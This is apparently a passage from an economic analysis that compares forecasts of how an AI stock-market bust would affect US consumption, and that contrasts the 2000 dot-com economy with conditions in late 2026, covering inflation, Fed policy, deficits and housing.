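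Chinn and Baker reach different conclusions mainly because Baker assumes a loss eight times as large. They use almost the same marginal propensity to consume (MPC). With Baker's loss of $24 trillion, Chinn's calculation gives a fall in consumption of $650 billion, or 2.9 percent, which is more than consumption grew in the previous year.

| | Loss on shares | Cents per dollar | AI investment | Interest rates | Result |
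|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | $24 trillion | 3 | Collapses, but not in the sum | Not considered | Consumption down by 2.1% of GDP; recession almost certain |
| The Economist | 8% of net worth | About 3.4 (implied) | Small next to consumption | Room to cut | Consumption down by 1.6% of GDP; recession, perhaps shallow |
| Econbrowser | $3 trillion | 2.7 | Mostly canceled by imports | Not considered | Slower growth |
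| Furman | AI gains disappear | Set by the model | Boom ends, 75% imported | Central bank follows a rule | Growth lower by 0.5 points, then 0.25 |
| Krugman | AI bubble bursts | Not given | Boom ends | Response probably inadequate | Recession almost certain, slow recovery |

The estimate depends much more on the MPC and the fall in share prices than on the import share of AI investment. If households' shares fall by 30 percent, raising the MPC from 1 to 3 cents increases the cut in consumption by $444 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP. With an MPC of 2 cents, halfway between Furman's figure and Baker's, increasing the fall in share prices from 15 to 50 percent adds $518 billion to the cut, or 1.5 percent of GDP. Lowering the import share from 75 to 50 percent adds only $110 billion to the fall in demand, or 0.3 percent of GDP. The import share has been debated at length, but its effect is too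 small to determine whether a bust would cause a recession.

The size of the fall in demand also depends on why AI share prices fall. In a conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*, Furman pointed out that customers can easily switch between AI companies, which makes it hard for any of them to keep high profits. In April 2026 the IMF listed this among the risks to share prices, and noted that it could happen even if AI raises productivity. Companies that use AI would then pay less for it. Their profits and share prices could rise while those of AI developers and cloud companies fell, which would reduce households' total losses.

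There was little sign of such gains by autumn 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that profit margins and revenue per worker were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500, according to Lichtenberg. If AI shares fell because customers found that AI was not worth paying for, no one else would gain what shareholders lost.

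None of these estimates measures credit well. Jared Bernstein, who took part in the same conversation, said that borrowing had become an added worry since he first warned of a bubble in October 2025. The large AI companies raised more than $100 billion of new debt once their investment outgrew their cash flow in late 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. The calculations for Baker's crash assume that businesses with no link to AI, such as restaurant chains, can still get loans. If they can't, the loss could exceed every figure in the tables.

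The evidence doesn't support the claim that a bust would "almost surely" cause a recession. Only two of the four technology busts with usable records ended in one, and by the calculation above, a 30 percent fall in share prices wouldn't cause one if people cut spending by 1 cent for each dollar they lost. Krugman's prediction of a slow recovery has better support, at least if a recession occurs, because employment took years to return to its old peak after both 2001 and 2008. Chinn's finding of a mild effect is sound for the loss he considered, but we can't infer much from it about a real crash.

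### The economy in 2000 and in late 2026

A crash does more damage if the economy is already weak or if policymakers have little room to respond.

| | 2000 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 4.1% (after revisions) | 2.6% expected for 2026 |
| Jobs | Unemployment about 4%, payrolls growing | Near full employment, payrolls shrinking slightly |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | Below 2% | Above the 2% target |
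| Federal Reserve | Rate at 6.5% after its last rise in May | Two or three more rises expected by spring |
| Federal budget | Surplus of more than $200 billion | Deficit of about $2 trillion |
| Federal debt held by the public | About a third of GDP | About as large as GDP |
| 30-year mortgage rate | About 8.5% in May | Almost 7% |
| Households' shares | 1.3 times GDP | 2.2 times GDP |

The economy was growing faster in 2000, so it could absorb a larger loss than it could today before output fell. Households also have far more to lose now. But the boom in shares has been smaller. Chinn calculates on Econbrowser that the value of households' shares has risen by a little over 40 percent after inflation, compared with 60 percent by the peak in 2000, so people may have formed fewer new spending habits based on their gains.

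Inflation is the difference from 2000 that matters most for interest rates. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF doesn't expect American core inflation to return to 2 percent until mid-2028. Most bank economists expect two or three more rate rises in the four months from December 2026. As now, oil prices had risen sharply by 2000, but core inflation stayed low, and the Federal Reserve could change course within months.

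The Federal Reserve could easily start by canceling the planned rate rises. If each would have been a quarter point, this would leave interest rates 0.5 to 0.75 points lower than forecasters had assumed, which wouldn't be enough to offset the crash. With a multiplier of 1.55, the initial 2.1 percent loss from a crash at 3 cents grows to about 3.3 percent of GDP. If each percentage point of rate cuts raises output by 0.75 percent, offsetting the whole loss would take more than four points of cuts. At 1 cent, it would take a little under two.

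How far the Federal Reserve can usefully cut its policy rate depends partly on the neutral interest rate, which neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many estimates of the inflation-adjusted neutral rate in the United States have risen by roughly a percentage point since 2020. When the neutral rate is higher, the policy rate is normally higher too, which leaves more room to cut before it reaches zero. But if hopes for AI are part of the reason for the rise, a bust would push the neutral rate back down. The Federal Reserve would then have to cut by up to a percentage point just to avoid holding the economy back.

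A fall in long-term interest rates could offset some of the lost demand. Hatzius estimates that these rates have risen by about one percentage point across rich countries since early 2026, and that the rise will reduce GDP by a total of 0.6 percent if it lasts. He attributes part of the rise to government deficits and AI-related borrowing. If AI borrowing accounts for a third of the rise, the end of the boom would restore about 0.2 percent of GDP, though only gradually, as people borrowed more in response to lower rates.

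Congress has less room to support demand than it had in 2001. That year the government mailed out $38 billion of tax rebates and still ran a surplus. Rebates of the same size relative to the economy would total about $125 billion today, and the government would have to borrow all of it. It could almost certainly borrow that much, but The Economist warns that in some heavily indebted countries, long-term rates might stay high or rise while central banks cut short-term ones. Existing law will also reduce support for demand in 2027, as the benefit of recent tax cuts fades and cuts to social programs begin. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November 2026, may delay or reverse some of the cuts to social programs.

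Housing provided much of the spending that replaced lost demand after the dot-com crash, but it would be less able to do so after an AI bust. With mortgage rates near 7 percent, many buyers can't afford a home, owners don't want to sell, and builders have little reason to start new projects. Lower rates would help new buyers, and many people have probably postponed buying homes. But refinancing would add less to spending than it did after 2000, because many owners took out mortgages at around 3 percent in 2020 and 2021 and would gain nothing by refinancing if rates fell from 7 to 5 percent.
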